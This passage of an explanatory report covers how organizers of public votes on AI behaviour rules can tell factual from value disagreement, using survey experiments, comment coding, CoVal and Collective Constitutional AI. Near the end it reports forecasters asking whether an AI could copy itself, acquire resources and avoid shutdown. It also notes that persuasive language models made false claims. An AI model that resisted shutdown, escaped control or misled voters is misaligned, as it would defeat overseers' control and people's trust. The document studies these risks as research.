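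Asking people which rate they had in mind can identify some of these voters. If a person says yes while thinking of one in 10,000, organizers can record a yes at that rate and leave the answer at one in a million blank. But some people will repeat the official figure without having used it, and others may give a false figure out of loyalty, as they do with ordinary belief questions.

### When a stated fact changes other beliefs

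People can also accept the stated fact and infer other things from it. A voter who reads that a vaccine injures one child in 10,000 may conclude that the company rushed it, that officials hid the early results, or that the disease must be terrible for anyone to have approved it. The voter may then want the warning because of the supposed cover-up rather than the injury rate.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a question *information equivalent* if they lead people to different beliefs only about the fact the researcher means to vary. They argue that this condition can fail because people respond to a new fact by also updating their beliefs about whatever usually goes with it in the real world. Only 14 percent of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed included any sign that the researchers were aware of this possibility.

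In a 2015 survey experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and said whether they would support attacking it. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers then asked about things the description had left out, such as the country's religion and wealth ten years earlier. People who had read that it was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and an ally of the United States. Any of these beliefs could have made them less willing to support an attack.

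One of the three remedies the researchers tried was telling people that the situation was general and not about a real country in the news. This made no difference, which suggests that an introduction that merely asks voters to answer as if the results were true may not work either.

Stating more of the background partly worked. Details about trade and alliances made people's beliefs about trade, alliances and joint military exercises more alike, but their beliefs about the country's religion, race and wealth still differed. The introduction to the vaccine questions also gives background, stating how dangerous the disease is and how many parents the warning puts off. It doesn't cover how carefully researchers tested the vaccine, so people may still infer that from the injury rate.

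Extra details can make the problem worse. If organizers add that regulators approved the vaccine after full trials, voters can less easily attribute a high injury rate to carelessness, and they may infer more strongly that the disease is dangerous. Too many details can also make a case implausible. Three of the 18 combinations in the conjoint question describe a vaccine that injures as many children as the disease does, and organizers would probably have to drop those combinations.

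The most effective remedy was a story in which chance decided the fact. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version, the president died and the military took over, and in the other, the president and the democracy survived. Because the outcome depended on where the bullet hit, people had little reason to think the two countries had different histories, and most of the differences in background beliefs became much smaller.

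A similar story for the vaccine might say that its maker had two preservatives that did equally well in trials, and a coin toss decided which one each country received. In the story, large studies years later find that the vaccine injures one child in a million with one preservative and one in 10,000 with the other. Researchers would randomly assign each participant to read that their own country had received one version or the other. Participants would have no reason to think the maker had been more careful with one version than with the other.

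Such stories create new problems. Many readers would ask why a country with the more dangerous version doesn't switch, and might want a warning for that reason. Dafoe and colleagues similarly worried that people might sympathize with a president who had survived a shooting, so they tested a second story, in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and got a similar result. The answers may also apply only to cases like the one in the story.

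Whichever remedy organizers choose, they can check whether it worked by comparing beliefs that the stated fact shouldn't affect. If people who first read "1 in 10,000" think researchers tested the vaccine less carefully than people who first read "1 in a million" do, that inference may explain some of the difference in support for the warning. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) suggests giving an additional fact to only some participants. Organizers could tell a random half that independent researchers had tested the vaccine thoroughly. If the injury rate then had less effect on that half's support for the warning, doubts about the testing probably explained part of its effect on the other half.

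### How much to ask

Every remedy adds reading, and tired participants may give the first acceptable answer instead of thinking. Dafoe and colleagues mention this as a possible drawback of detailed scenarios but didn't measure it. In the longer of the two experiments by Shou and colleagues, with 18 dilemmas and five questions on each, 22 of 106 people failed attention checks. In the shorter one, with eight dilemmas and one question on each, 16 of 300 failed. The experiments recruited people through different websites and used different checks, so length may not explain the difference.

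Organizers could ask every respondent the two fixed-fact questions, check what rate each had in mind, and divide the remaining questions among random groups. Organizers who want a conjoint experiment could run it on a separate sample.

Asking one person about both rates also has a drawback, because it invites comparison. Nelkin and colleagues found that people judged some moral choices differently when they saw the options together than when they saw them separately. A voter who has just rejected the warning at one in a million may feel that a much higher rate calls for a different answer. Organizers can check for this by comparing people's answers to only the first rate they saw. Suppose support differs by 40 points between the two rates when the same people answer both, but by only 15 points between people who saw the low rate first and people who saw the high rate first. Then the comparison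 has probably made voters look more responsive to evidence than they would be if they saw one figure in the news.

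## Coding comments, votes and ratings already collected

Many consultations end without asking about facts and values separately, so organizers have only votes, ratings and comments. Votes alone reveal little about why people disagree, because many combinations of beliefs and values can lead to the same vote. Comments often include reasons. Organizers can *code* the comments, votes or ratings, which means sorting them into defined categories using written rules.

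### What people write in public comments

US government agencies publish proposed regulations online and invite public comment, a practice called *eRulemaking*. *Argument Identification in Public Comments from eRulemaking* (Eidelman and Grom, 2019) reports that agencies receive millions of comments a year and have struggled to keep up with them.

*A Corpus of eRulemaking User Comments for Measuring Evaluability of Arguments* (Park and Cardie, 2018) describes 731 comments on a proposed debt collection rule, most of them from consumers. Two coders independently sorted the 4,931 statements in these comments into five categories, and a third person settled their disagreements.

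| Category | Example | Share of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A double penalty on the consumer is unfair | 44% |
| Testimony (personal experience) | Collectors ignored a request to put everything in writing | 23% |
| Policy | Collectors should not contact anyone but the debtor more than once | 17% |
| Fact | The process usually takes two years or more | 16% |
| Reference | A web address | Under 1% |

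Krippendorff's alpha for the coders' choice of categories was 0.648, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Given how common each category was, this means the coders chose the same label for roughly three statements in four. They disagreed mostly about whether to label a statement a value or a fact, or a value or testimony. For example, one commenter called it "unfortunate" that "they are allowed to deny due process", and the coders had to decide whether the main point was the regret or the legal claim.

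The coders also marked which statements supported which others, but their agreement on this was only 0.441. In the final count, even people who chose to comment on a proposed regulation gave some support for only 51 percent of their policy proposals and 28 percent of their value judgments.

### A codebook for votes on AI behavior

These categories need two changes before organizers can use them to separate beliefs from values. Park, Blake and Cardie designed them in *Toward Machine-assisted Participation in eRulemaking* (2015) to show what support each statement needs, because agencies have to weigh reasons and evidence. They classed the prediction "They will lose business eventually" as a value because nobody can yet have conclusive evidence for it. In a vote on an AI rule, a prediction like this is a belief about what would happen, so it belongs with the factual claims.

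The other change is to add a category for mixed claims. One commenter wanted airlines to ban peanuts completely, and argued that restricting them to certain flights was "not enough to protect the passengers". Park and colleagues coded this as a fact, but whether the restriction is "enough" depends on both how far peanut residue spreads and how much risk is acceptable.

With those changes, coders could work through each comment as follows:

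1. Split the comment into single claims. Separate a reason from the conclusion it supports, and a description from a judgment, even within one sentence. Leave out greetings.
2. For each claim, write down an observation that would settle it. It can be one that nobody has made yet, such as the result of a future trial.
3. Label the claim. If it says what the assistant should do, it is a *proposed rule*. If it reports something that happened to the writer or someone they know, it is a *personal experience*. Otherwise, it is *factual* if the observation would settle it completely, *mixed* if the observation would settle only part of it, and *value* if no observation would settle it.
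4. Link the reasons to the vote. Mark which claims the writer offers as reasons, and whether the argument would still support the vote if each factual claim turned out to be false.

Suppose someone who voted for the vaccine warning wrote: "My nephew had a seizure the day after his shot. These vaccines hurt more kids than doctors admit. If the assistant buries that, parents will stop trusting it, and they have a right to know the risks. Put the warning first."

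| Claim | What would settle it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The nephew had a seizure the day after his shot | His medical records | Personal experience |
| The vaccines hurt more children than doctors admit | Large studies of injury rates, compared with what doctors say | Factual |
| Parents will stop trusting an assistant that gives the warning late | A trial of both versions | Factual |
| Parents have a right to know the risks | Nothing | Value |
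| The assistant should give the warning first | Nothing | Proposed rule |

A factual claim can be false. Coders should also avoid inferring too much from a personal experience. The nephew may well have had a seizure, but this doesn't show that the vaccine caused it, or how often it happens to other children. If the comment had described only this experience, coders would have had to guess what the writer believed about the vaccine in general.

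This writer's vote rests on both factual and value reasons. Even if the vaccine turned out to be much safer than the writer thinks, the writer could still want the warning first because people have a right to know the risks. So coders should not count this vote as one that better information would change.

When a comment reports what someone else said, coders should label both the report and the claim it repeats. Park and colleagues classify "The governor said that the economy will recover soon" as a fact, because anyone can check whether the governor said it. But someone who writes "My doctor told me the vaccine causes seizures" is probably relying on the doctor being right, so the claim about seizures needs its own label.

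Missing reasons limit what coding can show. Suppose 60 of 100 voters support the warning. Of these, 12 give only a factual reason that the evidence contradicts, 10 give only a value, 8 give both, and 30 give no reason. If the 12 would change sides after learning the facts and the 10 would not, support would end up between 10 and 48 percent, depending on the other 38, even if no opponent changed sides. The range could be wider, because some of the 12 may also hold a value they didn't mention.

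### How well people tell fact from opinion

Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) suggests that if organizers saved work by asking participants to label their own comments, many of the labels would be wrong. Pew showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements and five opinions, and told them to call a statement factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not they thought it was accurate. Most got at least three of the five right in each set, which is only slightly better than guessing.

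Democrats and Republicans both tended to see their own side's statements as factual. Among Democrats, 89 percent correctly classified "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual, compared with 63 percent of Republicans. But 37 percent of Democrats classified as factual the opinion that a $15 federal minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", compared with 17 percent of Republicans. When people wrongly called a factual statement an opinion, they usually disagreed with it.

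In *Fact-opinion differentiation*, Mettler and Mondak (2024) analyzed a 2019 survey that used the same ten statements and two new ones. They found that 45.7 percent of respondents did no better than chance. Only 26 percent recognized "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a factual statement. That statement is false, and many people may have called it an opinion because they thought others were entitled to believe it. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer errors overall, but they made nearly as many errors that favored their own party as others did. Choosing well-informed coders may therefore not be enough to prevent partisan coding.

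Some of these errors come from having only two categories. Pew counted the minimum wage statement as an opinion, but it contains a prediction about the economy, so it would be a mixed claim under the codebook. Pew counted "ISIS lost a significant portion of its territory in Iraq and Syria in 2017" as factual, although "significant" is a judgment, and Mettler and Mondak say that in retrospect they would call it borderline. Pew also tested two statements that it considered borderline from the start. The first, that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, would be factual under the codebook because it predicts an effect. The second, that voter fraud "has undermined the results of our elections", is mixed because people can disagree about how much fraud would undermine a result.

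People can also label a statement as fact or opinion to express their partisan views. Graham and Yair (2025), in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, ran four experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Some participants first said whether they agreed with a statement or thought it was accurate, then labeled it as fact or opinion. This narrowed the gap between political opponents' labels. Without the extra question, expressive answers inflated the gap by about 50 to 60 percent in the United States and about 30 percent in Israel. The extra question didn't make people more accurate, because it removed both wrong labels given to make a point by people who knew the right one and right labels given only because they suited the person's side.

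Given these findings, coders should label claims without seeing how the writer voted or which party the writer supports. They can record whether they agree with each claim before labeling it, as in Graham and Yair's experiments. At least two coders with different politics should label the same sample, so that organizers can check whether the coders disagree more about one side's comments than the other's. These experiments tested ordinary survey respondents, and people who have practiced with a codebook may do better.

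### Language models as coders

A large consultation can produce more comments than people have time to code. Eidelman and Grom were developing software to find the arguments in public comments, classify the type of claim and detect which side the writer was on. A language model can now attempt this using a codebook written in plain English.

Two AI consultations have used models in this way. OpenAI had a model read participants' explanations of their rankings and judge whether each explanation supported a proposed change to the Model Spec, opposed it or didn't address it. For CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues used models to remove criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant. They warn that these decisions can reflect the model's quirks, and they had people review the work. Neither publication reports how often the model's labels matched a human coder's. OpenAI does describe one case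 in which its automated method missed something a researcher saw, that participants would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

Models have improved since then, but organizers should still test any model on a few hundred claims that people have coded by hand. Overall accuracy can be misleading when factual claims are rare. Suppose 160 of 1,000 claims are factual, about the same share as in the debt collection comments, and a model correctly labels 90 percent of the factual claims and 90 percent of the others. It will label 144 claims as factual correctly and 84 incorrectly, so over a third of the claims it labels factual will be something else. If most of those 84 came from one political side, that side would look more mistaken than it was.

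In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) review projects that use language models to summarize public input, combine opinions or predict how people would vote. They argue that models should not replace the fair and transparent procedures that people need to settle conflicts of interest and value. Using a model to label comments could affect how votes are counted, because developers might give less weight to a vote that the model attributes to a factual error. Organizers should at least publish the codebook and let participants correct the labels on their own comments.

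### OpenAI's rankings and explanations

In OpenAI's 2025 study, people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

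The last of these could be a factual disagreement, but the rankings can't show whether it is. OpenAI doesn't report whether participants wanted more criticism of pseudoscience than the Model Spec called for, or less. Suppose many of them preferred an answer that discussed astrology without criticizing it. They might have explained this choice in at least three ways:

- "Astrology really does predict what people are like." This is a factual claim, and the evidence contradicts it.
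- "Astrology is nonsense, but the user asked for a horoscope and shouldn't get a lecture." This person accepts the evidence and is expressing a value.
- "People who feel mocked only believe it more." This is a prediction that a trial could test.

All three people would have given the same ranking, so their written explanations are the most useful part of the study for separating factual disagreement from value disagreement. OpenAI's coding recorded which side each explanation supported, and a second round could record whether the reason was a factual belief or a value.

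Some gaps might also come from the model's interpretation of the Model Spec rather than from the public's beliefs or values, since participants may have agreed with the Model Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it applied the rules. The 80 percent figure also compares participants with the Model Spec and doesn't measure how much they disagreed with one another, which OpenAI left for future research.

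OpenAI concedes that inferring a general rule from comments on particular conversations is "not an exact science". To be certain, it would have to ask the participants about the proposed rule and its effects.

### The criteria on universal basic income

CoVal, which Hitzig and colleagues published in January 2026, comes from the same study. It contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for good answers. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which no other participant saw.

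CoVal has 13 criteria for a prompt that asks whether a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would help the US economy. All 13 count as proposed rules in the codebook because they say what the assistant should or shouldn't do, but they differ in what they reveal about the people who supported them.

| Subject | Number of criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 4 | Support claims with data from real trials and academic studies |
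| Balance | 4 | Give arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusions |
| Scope and background | 2 | Explain where the idea came from |
| Work and poverty | 3 | Treat the possibility that people would work less as a serious consideration |

The criteria on evidence, balance, scope and background reveal almost nothing about what people believe a basic income would do. For example, both supporters and opponents of the policy could want the assistant to cite trials.

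The criteria on work and poverty come closer to a factual dispute. One participant may want the assistant to take the loss of work incentives seriously because they expect many people to quit their jobs. Another may expect hardly anyone to quit, but think that a fair answer has to address the most common objection. Participants also opposed answers that hint that poor people are lazy, which they may have considered false, insulting or both. The third criterion combines a proposed rule, that a payment should prevent starvation but not cover all of a person's bills, with a prediction that people would then still have a reason to work.

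One of the criteria on balance is to stay neutral "unless there is overwhelming evidence" either way. Coders should record this as a proposed rule with a factual condition. People may have different standards for "overwhelming", which is partly a question of value, as Rudner argued about scientific evidence. Or they may share a standard and disagree about whether the research meets it. The rating shows only how much someone likes the rule, not what standard they hold or whether they think the research meets it.

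This condition is missing from CoVal-core, the shorter version of the dataset, which keeps up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. For basic income, the remaining criteria are that the assistant should cite evidence, present thorough pros and cons so that users can form their own conclusions, avoid implying that poor people are lazy, and discuss the effects on work. None of them covers what to do if the evidence becomes overwhelming. This may matter little for basic income, where economists still disagree, but if developers summarized criteria about a vaccine in the same way, they could lose the instruction on when to stop presenting two sides.

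Coders also need to know how many people rated each criterion. In the full dataset, a criterion's weight in an answer's score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion rated only by its author, who gave it a 10, has the same weight, even if it rests on a factual mistake that no other participant made.

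Coding the criteria perfectly would still leave much of the disagreement unexplained. When Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This figure doesn't show that the criteria are wrong, because a single score can't match everyone when people disagree.

### Balance and misinformation in Collective Constitutional AI

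Collective Constitutional AI has the least information about why people voted as they did. Huang and colleagues had 1,002 US adults submit statements about how an AI should behave and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. Software divided the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other. They kept statements for which the result was above about 0.72, which is the result when about 85 percent of each group agrees.

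The resulting list of 75 principles favors both balance and accuracy. One principle calls for "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides of a situation", and another for acknowledging that there can be more than one correct answer. Two others tell the model to avoid misinformation, and one of these also mentions conspiracy theories. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists the principle on misinformation and conspiracy theories as similar to one the company already had, and the one on balanced information as having no close match.

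These principles conflict when one side of a dispute is false. If a user asks whether the moon landing was faked, a model could follow the first principle by presenting both sides, or the second by saying the landing was real. The votes don't show which answer the public would prefer. A participant may have supported balance while thinking of abortion, and opposed misinformation while thinking of the moon landing. Participants may also disagree about what counts as misinformation.

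The researchers made the conflict harder to see when they merged three statements into the principle on balanced information. The three were requests for information on both sides of the political spectrum, on all sides of "a question or political disagreement", and on all sides of a situation. The merged version leaves out politics and applies to any situation, including a dispute about whether something happened. Before merging statements, organizers should code the kind of dispute each one covers and keep statements about political disagreements separate from statements about established facts.

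Participants were divided on two statements, one saying that an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and the other that it should put personal liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither statement contains a factual claim, so the disagreement was most likely about values, although some people may have been predicting which priority would make society better off. Huang and colleagues published the voting data, so other researchers could check whether the same people supported both balance and avoiding misinformation. But each statement received about 139 votes on average, and if the software had chosen statements at random, only about 20 people would have voted on both statements in any given pair.

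Huang and colleagues let the model resolve conflicts between principles. The model trained on the public's list answered that the moon landings were real and that the evidence was overwhelming. When asked whether climate change is real, it answered that it doesn't make such judgments, that scientists overwhelmingly agree climate change is real and caused by humans, and that it is up to scientists and citizens to determine the truth. A model trained on Anthropic's own principles declined to take a position on either question.

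To find out what the public wants, organizers could ask people whether the assistant should present several sides or give one answer on the moon landing, the causes of climate change, the effects of a higher minimum wage and the morality of abortion. They would also need to ask what people believe about the first three. Someone who wants to hear both sides on the moon landing may doubt that it happened, or may know that it did and think an AI should never take sides.

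## How much a split changes when people learn the facts

Organizers can tell people the real facts, instead of asking them to imagine some, and see whether their votes change. This gives a direct estimate of the evidence-adjusted split. Researchers have tried it with crime, immigration, taxes and vaccines. Correct information sometimes changes people's policy views, but it often changes only their beliefs about the facts.

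### Four ways to estimate an informed vote

The simplest method is a randomized experiment. Researchers give an accurate fact to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone for their policy views. Any difference between the two halves that is too large to be due to chance must come from reading the fact. The experiment tests only the facts researchers choose, and voters may care about others.

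This measure also understates the effect of a belief if some people reject the correction. In the four-group example, support for the vaccine warning would fall from 60 to 30 percent if everyone accepted the true rate of harm. If the correction persuaded only half of the alarmed voters in each group, support would fall only to 45 percent. Organizers who asked about beliefs afterward would see that half had accepted the figure, and could double the 15-point drop to get the full 30 points. But this assumes that the voters who rejected the correction would have reacted like those who accepted it, and they may have more other reasons for their vote.

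The second method simulates a fully informed public. Researchers take a survey that includes a political knowledge quiz and estimate how opinions vary with quiz scores among people of similar age, income, education and party. They then predict what each person would think with a top score. A 1998 analysis of American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 found that the actual public looked more progressive on some issues, and more conservative on others, than the simulated one.

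Simulations assume that knowledge causes the difference in opinion between better-informed and less-informed people, and that it affects similar people in the same way. The political scientist Larry Bartels argued that ignorance explained the public's support for the 2001 US tax cut, because better-informed people viewed it more negatively. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that support rose with knowledge among Republicans and conservatives. A simulation that ignored this difference between groups would have moved both sides toward the same answer.

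A general quiz can also miss the facts that matter. Someone can know who leads Congress and still be wrong about whether the crime rate is rising. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that a general quiz doesn't adequately capture the effect of specific facts like this.

The third method, the *deliberative poll*, comes from the political scientist James Fishkin. A random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts from opposing sides, and then answers the questionnaire again. In a 2019 event called America in One Room, about 500 voters did this over a long weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 percent to about 40. Democratic support for a $15 federal minimum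 wage fell from over 80 percent to about 60.

These are large changes, but a deliberative poll doesn't show how much of the change came from learning facts. Participants also hear arguments about fairness and meet people the policies would affect, so their values may change too. The result is a good estimate of what people would want after careful discussion, which is different from the evidence-adjusted split.

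The fourth method is to ask people what they think a policy would do and what they consider fair, then estimate how closely each answer is related to their support for the policy.

### Perceived effects and fairness in views on taxes

The economist Stefanie Stantcheva used this last method to study disagreement about taxes in *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021). She surveyed roughly 2,800 Americans about income tax and 2,400 about estate tax, which the US government charges on large inheritances. She asked them how people would react to higher taxes, who would gain or lose, whether inequality was fair and whether the government could be trusted.

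The analysis uses a *Gelbach decomposition*. In an invented example, Democrats score 1 point higher than Republicans on an index of support for progressive taxes. The parties differ by 0.5 points on whether taxes hurt the economy, and each point of that belief goes with a 0.2-point change in support, so the belief accounts for 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points of the gap. They differ by 1 point on fairness, and each point goes with a 0.5-point change in support, so fairness accounts for 0.5 points. The other 0.4 points remain unexplained. The result doesn't depend on which factor researchers consider first.

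Fifty-two percent of Republicans thought that higher taxes on high earners would hurt the economy, compared with 15 percent of Democrats. But Stantcheva found that this belief explained less of the gap between the parties' policy views than people's views about fairness, the benefits of redistribution and the government did.

These are correlations, and Stantcheva acknowledges that people may choose their beliefs to justify the policies they already support, so the surveys included an experiment. Participants watched a video about the economic costs of taxes, a video about who gains and who loses, a video that covered both, or no video. Among people who saw no video, 31 percent thought that taxing high earners would hurt the economy. The video on costs raised that share by 14 percentage points but had no effect on support for progressive taxes. The other two videos increased support, even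 though the one that covered both also made people more likely to expect economic harm.

The dispute over taxes can still be partly about facts. The videos explained how taxes work and avoided saying what policy should be, so the two that changed people's views did so with information. Views of the government are also partly factual. For example, someone may oppose a tax because they expect officials to waste the money. In the experiment, beliefs about economic costs had little effect on support, so an organizer who corrected only those beliefs would wrongly conclude that information made no difference.

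### Cases in which facts changed policy views

Gilens used ordinary surveys and randomized experiments to test how specific facts affect political views, including the direction of the crime rate and the share of the federal budget that goes to foreign aid. Many Americans would have held different views if they had known such facts. The effect was greatest among people who knew the most about politics in general, perhaps because they can more easily see what a new fact implies for a policy.

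Stantcheva describes a similar result from an experiment by Ilyana Kuziemko and colleagues. Many Americans think the estate tax affects ordinary families. When the researchers told people that only about one household in 1,000 pays it, support for the tax rose sharply. Information about the extent of inequality changed people's policy views only moderately, partly because it also reduced their trust in the government.

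The estate tax figure probably worked because it showed who pays, which was what people cared about. Something similar may be true of immigration. *Immigration is difficult* found widespread ignorance about the process of immigrating legally to the United States. Its results suggest that explaining how hard the process is is more likely to change policy views than correcting beliefs about how many immigrants there are or what effects they have.

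### Immigration figures and immigration policy

Americans tend to overestimate the number of immigrants, and those who overestimate it most tend to view immigration least favorably. If the overestimate caused the opposition, telling people the true number should reduce their opposition. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) tested this in seven experiments over 11 years. Accurate information lowered people's estimates of the immigrant population but did little to change their attitudes toward immigration.

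An earlier draft by Hopkins and colleagues describes the first four experiments, which excluded Hispanic respondents. Some people only guessed how many of every 100 US residents were born abroad, some guessed and then read that the true number was about 12, and some read the true number without guessing. They then rated whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, from 1 (increase a lot) to 5 (decrease a lot).

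In 2006, people who guessed and then read the figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to increase opposition. In 2008, the difference was in the other direction, with people who only read the figure averaging 3.53, compared with 3.83 for those who guessed. Two surveys in 2010, with nearly 1,900 people in total, found no consistent effect. Corrections made no clear difference even to people who had guessed above 35 percent.

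People may object to something other than the total number of immigrants. Someone who learns that 12 percent of residents were born abroad can still think that this is too many. Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020), in *Does Information Change Attitudes Towards Immigrants?*, therefore also gave people facts about who the immigrants were. They asked 1,193 Americans to estimate five figures: the shares of immigrants and of undocumented immigrants in the population, and immigrants' rates of unemployment, imprisonment and inability to speak English. They then showed the correct answers to a random half of the participants.

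People who saw the answers became less likely to think that immigrants commit more crimes than US citizens or that immigration had done the country more harm than good. They were also somewhat more willing to increase legal immigration. But their views on deportation, legalization and the number of green cards (permanent residence permits) didn't change significantly, and neither did an index of all the policy questions. They were also no more likely to sign a real petition for more green cards.

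A second experiment, with 802 people, had similar results, except that people who saw the facts donated 36 percent more to a pro-immigration charity. Four weeks later, they still remembered the figures fairly well. Their average estimate of the immigrant share was 15 percent, compared with a true share of 13 percent.

These averages combine groups that responded differently. When Grigorieff and colleagues combined the two experiments, they found that Republicans who saw the facts became significantly more favorable to immigration, in their policy views as well as their general beliefs. Republicans had started with more negative views than Democrats, so the gap between the parties narrowed. Organizers should therefore report the change within each group that disagreed, as well as the change in total support.

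### Corrected beliefs and unchanged votes

*Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (Barrera, Guriev and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment run during the 2017 French presidential campaign. The researchers randomly divided 2,480 people from regions where the far right was traditionally strong into four groups. One group read misleading statements about immigration by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate. Another read official figures on the same subjects, a third read both, and the fourth read nothing.

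Most people who saw the official figures learned them, and participants trusted those figures much more than Le Pen's. But reading Le Pen's statements raised the share who intended to vote for her by 5 percentage points, whether or not the official figures followed. The official figures alone didn't reduce support for her either, and they raised that support by 5 points among people who had overestimated unemployment among migrants.

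Barrera and colleagues think that reading anything about immigration, true or false, made the issue seem more important, which helped the candidate who talked about it most. Beliefs also mattered, since among people who read nothing, those who thought the situation with refugees was worse than it was were more likely to support Le Pen. The official figures could therefore have both reduced support for her by correcting beliefs and increased it by drawing attention to immigration.

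This second effect is probably weaker in a vote on a single AI rule, where people don't have to choose which issue matters most. But reading in a leaflet that a vaccine injures one child in a million may still make voters think more about injuries. Organizers could give a comparison group a leaflet about vaccine injuries that omits the rate. Any difference between the two groups would be more likely to come from the number itself.

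*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) is the closest study to the vaccine example. It tested four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine on 1,759 American parents in 2011. One message explained that there was no evidence that the vaccine causes autism. The other three described the diseases, showed pictures of sick children, or told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles. A control group read about feeding birds.

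Among parents with the least favorable views of vaccines, the message about autism reduced the estimated share who strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism in healthy children from 8.9 to 5.1 percent. But it also reduced the estimated share who said they would be very likely to give the vaccine to a future child, from 70 to 45 percent. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the correction prompted these parents to think of other concerns to defend their existing attitude. The study measured intentions, not actual vaccinations.

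None of the messages increased parents' intention to vaccinate. The story about the baby described the danger of measles, but among the parents least favorable to vaccines, it raised the estimated share who thought serious side effects were very likely from 7.7 to 13.8 percent. Emotional examples in a consultation's background material could have a similar effect on voters.

Healio's *Emphasis on child's direct benefit increased parents' intent to vaccinate with MMR* (2014) reports an experiment by Kristin Hendrix and colleagues with parents of infants. Parents were more willing to vaccinate when the message also explained how the vaccine would benefit their own child. Their beliefs about benefits may have mattered more than their beliefs about a particular risk.

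### Conversations with AI

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same short text, but a language model can respond to each person's doubts. In 2024, the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments in which about 2,200 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Some then had a three-round conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which replied to that evidence, while others talked to it about an unrelated subject. The conversations about the conspiracy reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

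So even strongly held beliefs can change when someone answers the reasons behind them. But the researchers didn't test whether participants' policy views also changed. They asked about intentions, and people who had discussed their theory became more willing to ignore or argue with others who believed it.

Experiments published in 2025 measured policy views directly. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talk to language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations moved people toward the model's position, and models that made more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Hause Lin and colleagues found that models could also change support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

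These results don't show how people would vote if they knew the truth, because the models were arguing for one side. They could leave out inconvenient facts, and some of their claims were false. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Organizers who want to use AI conversations to estimate how informed people would vote would need a model that answers voters' questions without recommending a vote. They should also check a sample of its factual claims and test whether using a different model changes the results.

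### A factual dispute about AI risk

People can also disagree about facts that nobody can check yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an *adversarial collaboration*, a study in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe for humanity. The "concerned" participants were experts on the subject and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 percent. The skeptics, mostly people with a record of accurate forecasting, put it at about 0.1 percent.

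According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the study took place in April and May 2023, after a larger forecasting tournament had revealed the same disagreement. Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. They considered questions that would be answered by 2030, such as whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For each question, they estimated the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes and if it was no.

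Such forecasts can show whether an answer would narrow the dispute. In an invented example, one camp puts the risk at 20 percent and the other at 1 percent.

| | Chance that evaluators find the ability | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| **Gap** | | **20 points** | **5 points** | **19 points** |

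If the evaluators find nothing, the gap will shrink from 19 points to 5. The question is useful because the camps expect different answers. If they agreed on how likely each answer was, the gap afterward, averaged over the possible answers, would be the same as the gap now, unless one answer would leave the skeptics more worried than the concerned camp.

In the study, learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two camps, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. Neither camp moved much toward the other during the study. The camps were closer on a broader question, whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. The skeptics' median forecast was 30 percent, and the concerned camp's was 40 percent.

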